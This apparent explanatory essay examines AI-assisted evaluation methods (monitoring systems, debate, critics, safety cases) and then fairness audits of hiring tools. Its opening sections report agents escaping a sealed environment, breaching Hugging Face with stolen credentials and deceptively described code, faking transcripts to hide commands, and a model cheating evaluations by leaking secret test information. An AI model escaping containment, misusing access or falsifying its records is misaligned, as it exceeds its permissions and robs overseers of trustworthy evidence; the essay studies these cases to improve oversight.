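OpenAI replayed the July incident with this system running. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sealed environment, and more than 30 hours before the point at which they had originally breached Hugging Face. In a September incident, the system detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September result is stronger evidence, because OpenAI already knew what the July attack looked like when it ran the replay. But we cannot work out how many incidents the system misses from the ones it caught. The system also gives AI models more responsibility than a critic has, because a person may never see a case that an investigative agent wrongly dismisses.

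#### How METR read 70,000 messages

In METR's investigation of the July incident, researchers had to rely on AI to review a record they could not read themselves. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent to each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process).

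The researchers used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to search this material. These agents often divided the work among large groups of other agents, in several layers. Together, the agents found patterns and selected a small number of passages for people to inspect. METR estimates that the computing would have cost about $400,000 at commercial prices, but OpenAI provided free credits to cover it.

The researchers checked as much as they could by hand, but a message or a line of reasoning was hard to interpret without a lot of context. The AI agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings, and the researchers had to accept much of it. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

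METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change, with a harmless-looking description, to a private Hugging Face project. The AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first reviewer might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, given that the other agents had approved the change. The second review repeated the bias of the first. A critic instructed to argue for the harsher interpretation, or a model from another developer, might have done better, but both remedies would need testing.

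GPT-5.6 Sol was an especially awkward choice of reviewer because about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of it. METR saw no sign of lying in its analysis but could not rule this out.

The researchers were able to check some of their data more rigorously. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. This is a good way to check for missing records, but it does not measure how often the AI reviewers misinterpreted the records they had.

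METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors. The main handicap was therefore a lack of time rather than expertise, and AI assistance helped METR understand the incident far faster than it otherwise could have. The case is weaker evidence about records that no person could understand.

It also shows that a record can be false, since some agents found a way to make their transcripts display one command while they ran another. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes, although all the ones it found were small experiments and easy to spot. A debate about what an agent did needs a record that both debaters accept, and better arguments cannot replace missing or altered evidence. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI now recommends keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can edit.

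#### When the score depends on a decision

Even when evaluators know exactly what a model did, they may not know how to score it. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to one task to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

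If METR counts these attempts as failures, as it usually does, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it leaves them out, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours, far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

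A critic could help METR find cheating it had missed, and a debate might settle whether a particular submission broke the rules, but neither would determine which estimate to use. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how well the model solves problems by legitimate means. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can get past an obstacle by any means has reason to count at least some of the cheating as success. Much of the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours therefore comes from a choice about what to measure, which people would still have to make even if they understood the entire record.

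### Why a good training signal is not yet an evaluation

Success in training does not show that a judge is suitable for an evaluation, because training can succeed even when nobody knows the judge's error rates. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of honest records and 40% of falsified ones. A model rewarded for each acceptance earns more on average when it is honest, so training pushes it towards honesty. The developer doesn't need to know either percentage, as long as honest work continues to earn more.

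An evaluator who wants to know how often the agent is honest does need them. If the judge accepts 64% of the agent's records and a share *h* of them are honest, then

0.64 = 0.70*h* + 0.40(1 − *h*),

which gives *h* = 80%. If the judge actually accepts 50% of falsified records, the same result means that only 70% are honest. If it accepts 60% of them, the figure is 40%. The acceptance rate alone therefore tells her very little about the agent.

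Elasky and colleagues could measure these errors because they used programs and puzzles with known answers. In the three pairings where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, while the share of correct solutions the judge rejected stayed roughly the same. They also suggest testing whether their two conditions for a useful critic hold before relying on one.

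The evaluator could measure her judge's errors by planting falsifications in records she knows are honest. If the judge caught 190 of 200, she could estimate its detection rate at 95%, with a confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. This estimate would apply only to falsifications like the ones she planted. The agent's own falsifications might be harder to detect, particularly if it had been trained with the same judge. Kenton and colleagues' solver, for instance, learned to insert fake remarks from the judge.

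Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some evidence out of training. OpenAI's guidelines recommend hiding a model's written-out reasoning from automated graders. If graders rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, the model could learn to write such reasoning while behaving as before. Hiding the reasoning from graders makes it more likely to remain informative when an evaluator reads it. METR cites OpenAI's restraint on this point as one reason to expect the company to notice serious misalignment.

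### Inferring risk

After grading the agent's records, the evaluator has to argue from the grades to a conclusion about whether the agent is safe to use. Her safety case would be a tree of claims. The top claim, that the agent is safe to use, might rest on claims that the test resembled real research, that the judge catches most falsifications, and that other people would repeat any important experiment. Critics could search each claim for weaknesses, and debaters could argue over the most doubtful one.

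#### A safety case that relies on debate

In Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch, the developer instead uses debate to train the agent, and argues that the agent is safe because this training made it honest. The argument requires six conditions to hold.

The verdicts provide a trustworthy reward only if the human input is good, and the experiments on bias and manipulation give some reason to doubt that it is. Elasky and colleagues tested a narrower requirement, whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal than simpler methods. Debate did so only for some pairs of models.

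The newer debate protocols guarantee that dishonest debaters cannot win with obfuscated arguments, but only for questions that can be split into parts in a stable way, and not every research question can.

Training has to converge on the honest strategy that the theory predicts. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to make false claims when the judge was weak enough.

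**Training must explore enough strategies.** If the agent could falsify results but never tries to during training, no verdict penalises falsification. The agent may keep the ability and use it later, in a situation that training did not include. This is the problem of unelicited behaviour again, and better verdicts during training would not solve it.

Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training to keep the agent honest while it is in use. The company would have to keep holding debates about the agent's real work, and the judges' verdicts would have to remain reliable as that work changes.

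**The setting tolerates some mistakes.** The company may be able to tolerate one false result in 1,000 if other researchers repeat the important experiments. It could not accept this error rate if a single action could give the agent control of the company's computers.

If each of the six conditions independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all six held would be about 53%. The agent might still be safe if one of them failed, but this argument would no longer show that.

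#### What OpenAI proposes

OpenAI has proposed safety cases that depend much less on the agent's honesty. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because the complexity that comes with new levels of capability makes it hard for them to meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

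The guidelines combine efforts to train models well with measures to contain and monitor them. AI agents and people would both review training data to avoid rewarding models for cheating. Other models would attack the sealed environments to find gaps. A live monitoring system would alert a person on call and could pause a run automatically. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to grade other models, so that they can remove its effects.

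AI review could strengthen several parts of such a safety case, but the case would not fail just because one reviewer model was wrong. Containment, for example, might still stop an agent that had deceived its monitor. These safeguards are not fully independent, since a capable agent might defeat more than one of them. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process. It also wrote that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during the research phase, so it depends heavily on security and containment.

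### What the methods' supporters expect

AISI and Google DeepMind have both contributed research on debate. One argument for such work is that people may soon have no alternative to AI assistance. Transformer reports that AI companies have in effect admitted that they will have to hand safety work over to AI once AI systems improve themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said the companies fear that humanity would otherwise be "left in the dust". This possible dependence on AI is a reason to develop the methods, but it does not make their verdicts more reliable.

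Leike is optimistic about the more modest goal of building a model that is about as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. He thinks this is much easier than aligning a superhuman system directly, though he also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models are not really superhuman. One obstacle, according to Greenblatt, is that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because doing so can reduce their reward. A separate critic might avoid this if its reward depends on finding real problems.

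Paul Christiano, who helped propose both amplification and debate, was less reassuring in lectures he gave in late 2026. He called current fixes for misaligned AI "promising but partial" and said that developers may need to slow down or stop. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, which republished the lectures, he thinks that none of the fixes can yet be counted on to work and that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He was assessing the available fixes as a whole, not debate in particular.

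## What the methods could add to fairness audits

A company uses an AI tool to decide which job applicants to interview. The tool selects 30% of the applicants in group A and 24% of those in group B, and it writes a short comment on each person. An auditor has to find out whether the gap is more than chance, whether the comments treat the groups differently, and whether any difference she finds is wrong. To measure the gap, she mainly needs data. There may be hundreds of thousands of comments, far more than she could read, so AI assistance can help most with comparing them. Deciding what is wrong is harder to delegate, because people who agree on every fact about the tool may still disagree about whether it is fair.

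### Measuring a disparity

One common measure is the selection-rate ratio, the lower selection rate divided by the higher. Here it is 24/30, or 0.8. US federal agencies use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so this tool only just passes.

A different measure, equal error rates, takes into account who was qualified. It requires the tool to reject the same share of qualified applicants in each group and to accept the same share of unqualified ones. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants:

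| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 280 |
| Qualified and selected | 240 | 168 |
| Unqualified and selected | 60 | 72 |
| Total selected | 300 | 240 |

In both groups, the tool selects 60% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones, so its error rates are equal even though its selection rates differ. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) explains that an auditor can compare selection rates using only the tool's decisions, but to compare error rates she must also know the right answer in each case.

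She also has to rule out chance. If the true selection rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases she needs from each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 gives her at most a 5% risk of reporting a gap that does not exist, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting one that does. She needs about 855 cases per group if the rates are 30% and 24%, and about 7,350 if they are 26% and 24%.

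The auditor needs many more cases if she looks at people who share several characteristics, such as older women with a disability. Eight yes-or-no characteristics define 256 groups, and 7,350 cases from each would be about 1.9 million. If she compared 255 of the groups with the remaining one and none of the gaps were real, she would expect about 13 false alarms. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, she could divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, but would then need about 19,500 cases per group, or five million in all.

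A debate would not reduce these numbers, because the auditor already knows how to compare two percentages. A critic could suggest groups she had not thought of, but each suggestion would require more data and create another chance of a false alarm.

#### Getting the data

Realistic test cases, such as job applications and patient records, are sensitive, and hospitals, employers and civil-society groups each hold only some of them. Biswas and colleagues propose that several auditors test a model on their own records and share only the counts. In a simulation with 20 auditors whose records differed greatly, many found a gap in the opposite direction from the true one. Adding up the counts solves this, provided that the auditors' combined records represent the people the model serves.

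But the auditors have to trust each other. In another simulation, two dishonest auditors among 22 made a biased model look fair by submitting false counts. Biswas and colleagues' defence collects the counts in rounds and gives less weight to auditors whose new reports do not fit their earlier ones. No very or moderately unfair model passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. The method works least well for models close to the threshold, because a small distortion can change the verdict.

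An auditor who already has suitable records can choose more efficiently which ones to test. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) uses small language models to imitate the system under audit. Two imitations fit all the system's answers so far, but one makes the gap between groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The auditor then queries the system on the cases where the two disagree most, which narrows the range of possible gaps.

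Hartmann and colleagues measured how much better a system ranked examples for one group than for another. On a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased, their method needed 144 queries to estimate this gap with an average error below 0.02, while ordinary sampling from each group needed 5,956. On a commercial model that matched biographies to professions, their method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. The saving on the commercial model was much smaller when the target error was 0.05, with 148 queries instead of 212.

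These figures can't be compared with the 7,350 cases above, which are for a different measure and a different standard of evidence. The method also requires records that already show each person's group and the right answer. Questioning the system takes less work with this method, but someone still has to assemble a pool of records, which numbered about 50,000 in each of these experiments.

#### Getting access

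Auditors and companies often argue about access to a model's internal workings. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that such access matters less for measuring a gap than data and computing power. They trained neural networks to estimate the gap in 1,650 small artificial classifiers. Access to a classifier's internal layers reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the estimating network was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to measure it.

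The result changes if the company might cheat. Goyal and colleagues also simulated a developer who receives one question and returns the classifier's answer to another. An auditor who saw only the final decisions could do no better than guess whether this was happening, however much data she had, while access to the internal layers helped considerably. The company in our example could therefore reasonably refuse to give access to its model's internal layers for a simple measurement, but the auditor would have more reason to insist on it if she doubted that the answers were genuine. The experiments used classifiers with only five inputs, so the exact trade-offs may differ for large language models.

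#### Audits that expire

A correct measurement may also stop being true. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked language models whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The founders differed only in name, gender and university. The study made 248,400 calls to models from five providers over 13 months.

Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used to access it. Only a version of GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, and it behaved differently. It gave founders from elite universities about €13,000 more than other founders, down from about €17,000. Taken together, nine effects that Facchini had measured changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single change was significant under the strictest test. The results cannot show whether the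 provider had changed the model or only the way it served the model.

The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 test runs, including those of the newer models, but its form varied. The older DeepSeek model funded founders from elite universities seven percentage points more often and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often, but the gap in amounts was only about €9,400. An auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly gone.

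New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, while the providers Facchini studied promise between zero and six months' notice of changes. Facchini recommends auditing several models of the same kind, recording which version produced each response, and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. AI assistance could make repeat audits cheaper, but someone would still have to tell the auditor when the model changes.

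### Judging open-ended answers

The tool's comments are harder to audit than its decisions. If it calls one applicant "supportive" and another "decisive", the auditor has no answer key for checking whether this reflects a stereotype. She could judge a few pairs of comments herself, but a small bias may be visible only across thousands of pairs.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used a language model to check whether OpenAI's chatbots treated users differently because of their names. They had six chatbot models answer real users' questions as if the user had a name associated with a particular gender or race. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the answers. The study covered 66 kinds of task and millions of conversations.

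GPT-4o was initially a poor judge of stereotypes. When the researchers told it which answer went to a woman and which to a man, it called almost any difference harmful. It often contradicted itself by doing the same when they swapped the labels. The researchers therefore hid the labels and asked it which assignment, if either, would reinforce a harmful stereotype. They then subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. If chance alone decides whether Mary or John gets advice to become a nurse, the two rates cancel out.

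By this measure, harmful gender stereotypes occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of answers to randomly chosen English questions. They were more common when users asked for a story, with rates above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and below 1% for the others. GPT-4o's evaluations also showed no significant differences in the quality of answers.

#### How well the model agreed with people

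The researchers asked a diverse group of online workers to rate some of the same kinds of answers. The table compares the workers' average ratings with those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The other columns show how often each model and the workers agreed on the direction of the stereotype.

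| Comparison | GPT-4o, correlation | GPT-4o, same direction | Llama, correlation | Llama, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% | 0.82 | 87% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% | 0.77 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% | 0.66 | 46% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% | 0.69 | 58% |

An auditor who tested GPT-4o as a judge of gender bias alone would have trusted it too much on race. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that models from other companies did not agree with people substantially more than GPT-4o did. This is true for gender, but on Hispanic names Llama's correlation with people's ratings was twice GPT-4o's. The gender comparison used only 50 pairs of answers, and if the others were about as small, part of this difference may be due to chance. The difference is still a reason to test more than one AI judge on each kind of bias.

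Agreement with people is also an imperfect standard. In one example, a user asked for software similar to a document-management program. GPT-4o rated one list of products as certainly more technical than another, while the workers leaned slightly the other way. Eloundou and colleagues suggest that an expert might have agreed with the model, because the products on that list have more advanced features. In another example, GPT-4o gave an equally certain rating that one correction of a user's grammar used simpler language, while people were almost evenly divided. The correlations therefore measure how well a model can stand in for average raters, but not whether it can judge answers that those raters would misunderstand.

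#### Narrow questions and broad ones

More recent audits suggest that AI judges agree with people more on narrow questions than on broad ones. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports substantial to near-perfect agreement between trained annotators and AI judges that only had to check differences between descriptions of images, without seeing the images. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), an AI judge rated answers on broader qualities, and its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was.

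*BiasTrace* (2026) used an AI judge in an audit to label steps in the reasoning that models write, such as an assumption about a demographic group. The judge's agreement with people varied widely between labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.64 and 0.84 for four labels, but only between 0.30 and 0.46 for two others. The study dropped two more labels because agreement was lower still. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that the audit does not cover behaviours the judge could not identify reliably.

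*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that an AI judge agreed with two human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other, and concludes that the judge was not a significant source of error. Both annotators were authors of the study, so the judge's agreement with them mainly shows that it applied the authors' idea of a stereotype consistently. People from the groups concerned might have a different idea of what counts as a stereotype.

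An audit's result also depends on which part of an answer the judge examines. *BiAxisBias* (2026) used three AI judges to assess models' explanations for their answers. In 34% of comparable responses, either the chosen answer or the explanation showed bias, but not both. The hiring tool could likewise select applicants evenly and still write stereotyped comments about them.

These results give some support to decomposition. The auditor could break the question of whether a comment is biased into smaller ones, such as whether it mentions family responsibilities, whether the CV supports each claim, and whether the comment changes when she changes the applicant's name. She could check a sample of the answers herself. However, her questions would need to cover the ways a comment can be unfair, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that a model may overlook biases that people would notice.

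Debate could help with doubtful cases by identifying a test that would settle the disagreement. Suppose a critic claims that the tool calls women "supportive" because of their gender, and a second model replies that these women used the word in their own applications. The auditor could then have the tool comment on the same applications several hundred times with the names swapped. If the tool uses "supportive" for women's names regardless of which application they appear on, the critic is right about the cause.

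Some disagreements would remain. Eloundou and colleagues mention that a chatbot might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Swapping names can show that the name caused the recommendation, but people can still disagree about whether the recommendation reflects a harmful stereotype.

#### When people disagree about bias

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult it is to use ordinary people's judgments as a standard. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write everyday scenarios with two reasonable choices, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played people of different races, genders and political views, with 20 characters per group. Because the researchers searched for scenarios in which the groups chose differently, the 506 cases they found don't measure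 how common such differences are.

The researchers showed 306 of the cases to 500 American adults, who saw two cases at a time and chose which one more urgently needed a review for bias. On pairs repeated to measure agreement, people chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Over 8,010 comparisons, however, 36 cases received clearly higher priority and 34 clearly lower priority. In randomly shuffled data, an average of only 17 cases would have stood out.

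In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it realistic. In their explanations, some participants dismissed differences that matched a familiar stereotype, and a few objected to differences because they contradicted one. An AI judge trained to agree with these people might learn to overlook the stereotypes they found believable.

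Alexander and colleagues recommend including the communities concerned and recording dissenting views alongside the overall ranking. Average priorities can hide a consistent pattern. For example, gender cases received the lowest priority, although the model repeatedly portrayed non-binary people as avoiding others. Critics could point out such patterns to reviewers.

### Harm that no single part shows

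Decomposition can fail even if every part of an audit is accurate. Suppose the company is hiring for two jobs, and the tool selects 40% of applicants for the first and 10% for the second, regardless of group. Group A has 1,000 applicants for the first job and 500 for the second, while group B has 700 and 800. The tool then selects 450 of the 1,500 applicants in group A, or 30%, and 360 of the 1,500 in group B, or 24%. An auditor who examines each job separately finds no gap, but the overall gap is the same as in the opening example.

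Which result matters depends on how people came to apply. If they chose freely between the jobs, the separate results may better show how the tool treats them. If the company's own advertising system steered group B towards the job with fewer openings, the separate results hide the harm. The hiring tool's records would not include the advertisements, so no questions about those records could reveal the steering. Biswas and colleagues point out that separate and combined results can even show gaps in opposite directions, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

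Personal AI agents could cause similar harm through many small decisions. In 20 of Alexander and colleagues' cases, the characters chose between a formal channel, such as an online booking system, and an informal one, such as a text message. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal channel 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. Either choice is reasonable on any one occasion. But if a real agent chose informal channels more often for some users over several years, those users might have fewer written records to support a refund claim, an appeal or a complaint.

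The researchers told the model which group each character belonged to, so the result does not show that commercial agents behave this way. But it suggests that auditors should follow whole sequences of decisions and measure their final effects. Decomposition would help explain an overall disparity, but an audit that looked only at the parts could miss it.

### Deciding which disparities are wrong

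The hiring tool's error rates are equal across the two groups, but its recommendations are less reliable for group B. Of the 300 people it selects from group A, 240 are qualified, or 80%. Of the 240 it selects from group B, 168 are qualified, or 70%. The tool therefore fails a third standard, calibration, which requires a score or recommendation to be equally reliable for every group.

The company could make the recommendations equally reliable by having the tool select 42 unqualified people from group B instead of 72. Of the 210 people it would then select from that group, 80% would be qualified. But it would accept 5.8% of unqualified applicants in group B and 10% in group A, so the error rates would no longer be equal. Group B's selection rate would also fall to 21%, which is 0.7 times group A's and fails the four-fifths rule. If the company instead raised group B's selection rate to 30%,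 it would have to accept more of that group's qualified applicants, unqualified applicants, or both, and the error rates would again differ.

The reason is visible in a formula. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants the tool selects, and *f* the share of unqualified ones it selects. The share of selected people who are qualified is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

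If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result generally differs too. The conflict disappears if both groups have the same share of qualified people (the base rate) or if the tool makes no mistakes. A more accurate tool can reduce the conflict, but an auditor cannot resolve it through better reasoning.

Someone therefore has to decide which standard matters more. Equal error rates give qualified people in both groups the same chance of an interview. Calibration makes recommendations equally reliable for both groups, so managers have no reason to trust them less for one. The four-fifths rule limits differences in who gets interviews, whatever their cause. The same issue arises in Facchini's results, where every model favoured founders from elite universities. Facchini takes no position on whether this is unfair, because an elite degree might be a sound economic reason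 to invest.

#### Debate without a right answer

A debate about these standards would have no answer key. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied how AI debaters behave on such questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, before their separate experiment on supersonic aircraft and other factual subjects. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, kept the 145 on which four models gave consistent answers, and treated each model's usual answer as its prior belief. The models then debated each other, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner.

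Before some debates, the researchers asked a model which side it wanted to argue. They also described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's prior belief, such as a vengeful person for a model that put duty before revenge. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to prefer, but rarely switched when they received no description. In a fairness audit, debaters who knew the company wanted to keep its tool might similarly choose the arguments the company hoped to hear.

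The outcome of the debates also depended on speaking order and the debaters' skill. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had an advantage in all but one pairing of models. Having both sides write each speech at the same time removes the second speaker's extra chance to reply. In simultaneous debates, OpenAI's o3 had a win rate above 70%, even though each model argued both sides of every question. A company that could choose a more persuasive model to defend its tool would have an advantage unrelated to whether the tool is fair.

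Carro and colleagues also found that the judge usually chose the same side of a question regardless of who was debating, about 85% of the time in simultaneous debates. They think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. However, the arguments for that side may also have been better, and this measure cannot separate the two explanations.

In one result more favourable to debate, models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had originally preferred. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But another model rated arguments against a debater's prior belief as clearer and more relevant, so an auditor who chose the better-written case could favour the side its author did not believe. Even if sincerity helps a debater win, a sincere model can be mistaken about what is fair. The experiment used only AI judges,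 and people might respond differently.

#### Exposing reasons or rewarding persuasion

Supporters of debate could reply that an auditor can benefit from a debate even without a right answer. In the hiring case, one debater might defend equal error rates, and the other might ask how the company decided who was qualified. If the company used ratings from past managers, and those managers had underrated people in group B, the table above would understate the number of qualified people in that group. The tool's error rates might then be unequal. An auditor who had trusted the table would learn that it rested on a disputable assumption.

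A debate can also show people what they would be giving up. A debater defending calibration would have to admit that it lowers group B's selection rate to 21% in this example. Someone who supports calibration in general might change her mind when she sees this figure, or conclude that the company should look for qualified people in group B whom it currently overlooks.

Critics could accept all of this and still object to having a judge declare a winner, because the verdict might make a choice between values look like a technical finding. If the company selects the debaters, writes the judge's instructions and then announces that the debate favoured calibration, applicants who lose out would struggle to tell who made that choice. Facchini uses a definition of accountability in which an organisation explains its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The debate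 weakens that relationship if an AI judge's verdict replaces the company's own explanation.

The objection is much stronger when debate decides the outcome than when it only informs the decision. An auditor could publish both sides' arguments, have people check the factual claims, and leave the verdict to a regulator or another accountable body. This would keep most of the benefit of exposing hidden assumptions. Persuasive arguments could still mislead the officials, but the people affected would at least know whom to challenge.

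### A sandwiching test for fairness audits

Researchers could adapt sandwiching to test whether AI assistance makes people better fairness auditors. In the design proposed below, a reference panel would score the work of lay auditors with no training in employment law or statistics. The panel would include experts, such as recruiters, statisticians and employment lawyers, as well as people from the groups the tool may harm.

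1. Researchers prepare records from several hiring tools. They add disparities of known size to some of the tools, as Hartmann and colleagues did with their hate-speech detector.
2. Panel members examine the records without AI help. Each gives a verdict and reasons before talking to the others.
3. Researchers randomly assign lay auditors to work alone, with a model that answers questions, with a single AI advocate, or with two debaters.
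4. The lay auditors report which disparities exist, which comments are stereotyped or of lower quality, and which differences the company should correct.
5. Researchers compare the reports with the known disparities and the panel's verdicts, and also score the model working alone.

Because the disparities are known, researchers can score the measurements against them in the usual way. A method would pass this part if people using it did better than both unaided people and the model alone. The tools should include one like the two-job example, where the gap appears only in the combined results, to test whether the method encourages people to look at the whole system.

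For the comments, the researchers would have to rely on the panel, which is a weaker standard. Suppose 70% of a large panel considers a comment stereotyped. Someone who gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen member 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen members agree only 58% of the time. A method could therefore seem better than the panel's members just by predicting the majority. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* reports a similar effect. Its AI judge agreed with people's average ratings more closely than individual annotators agreed with each other. The paper suggests this is probably because averaging smooths out individual differences.

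Before scoring the lay auditors, the researchers would need to find out why panel members disagreed. Some may have missed a fact or understood a term such as "qualified" differently. If the members agree once they have the same facts and definitions, the researchers can use their revised answer. Showing members some cases twice would also help, because someone who changes her answer without new information may be unsure.

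Disagreement that remains after these steps may reflect different values or experiences. Suppose 80% of the experts consider a comment acceptable, but only 30% of the people from the affected group do. If the panel has equal numbers of each, 55% of its members consider the comment acceptable. Treating that narrow majority as the right answer would hide the disagreement between the groups, which is the most important result. The researchers should report both groups' figures and should not count a lay auditor as wrong for siding with either group. The affected group's view should not automatically decide the answer either, since anyone can find a familiar stereotype believable.

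The researchers could test how well lay auditors understand the dispute over what the company should correct. After using the method, the auditors would state the main reasons on each side, identify the facts that would change the answer, and say who would gain or lose from each choice. The researchers could score these responses against the panel's written reasons. They could also repeat the debates with the speaking order reversed or with the stronger debater on the other side. If the lay auditors' verdicts change with the order or the debater, the method is rewarding persuasion, even if their average agreement with the panel has improved.
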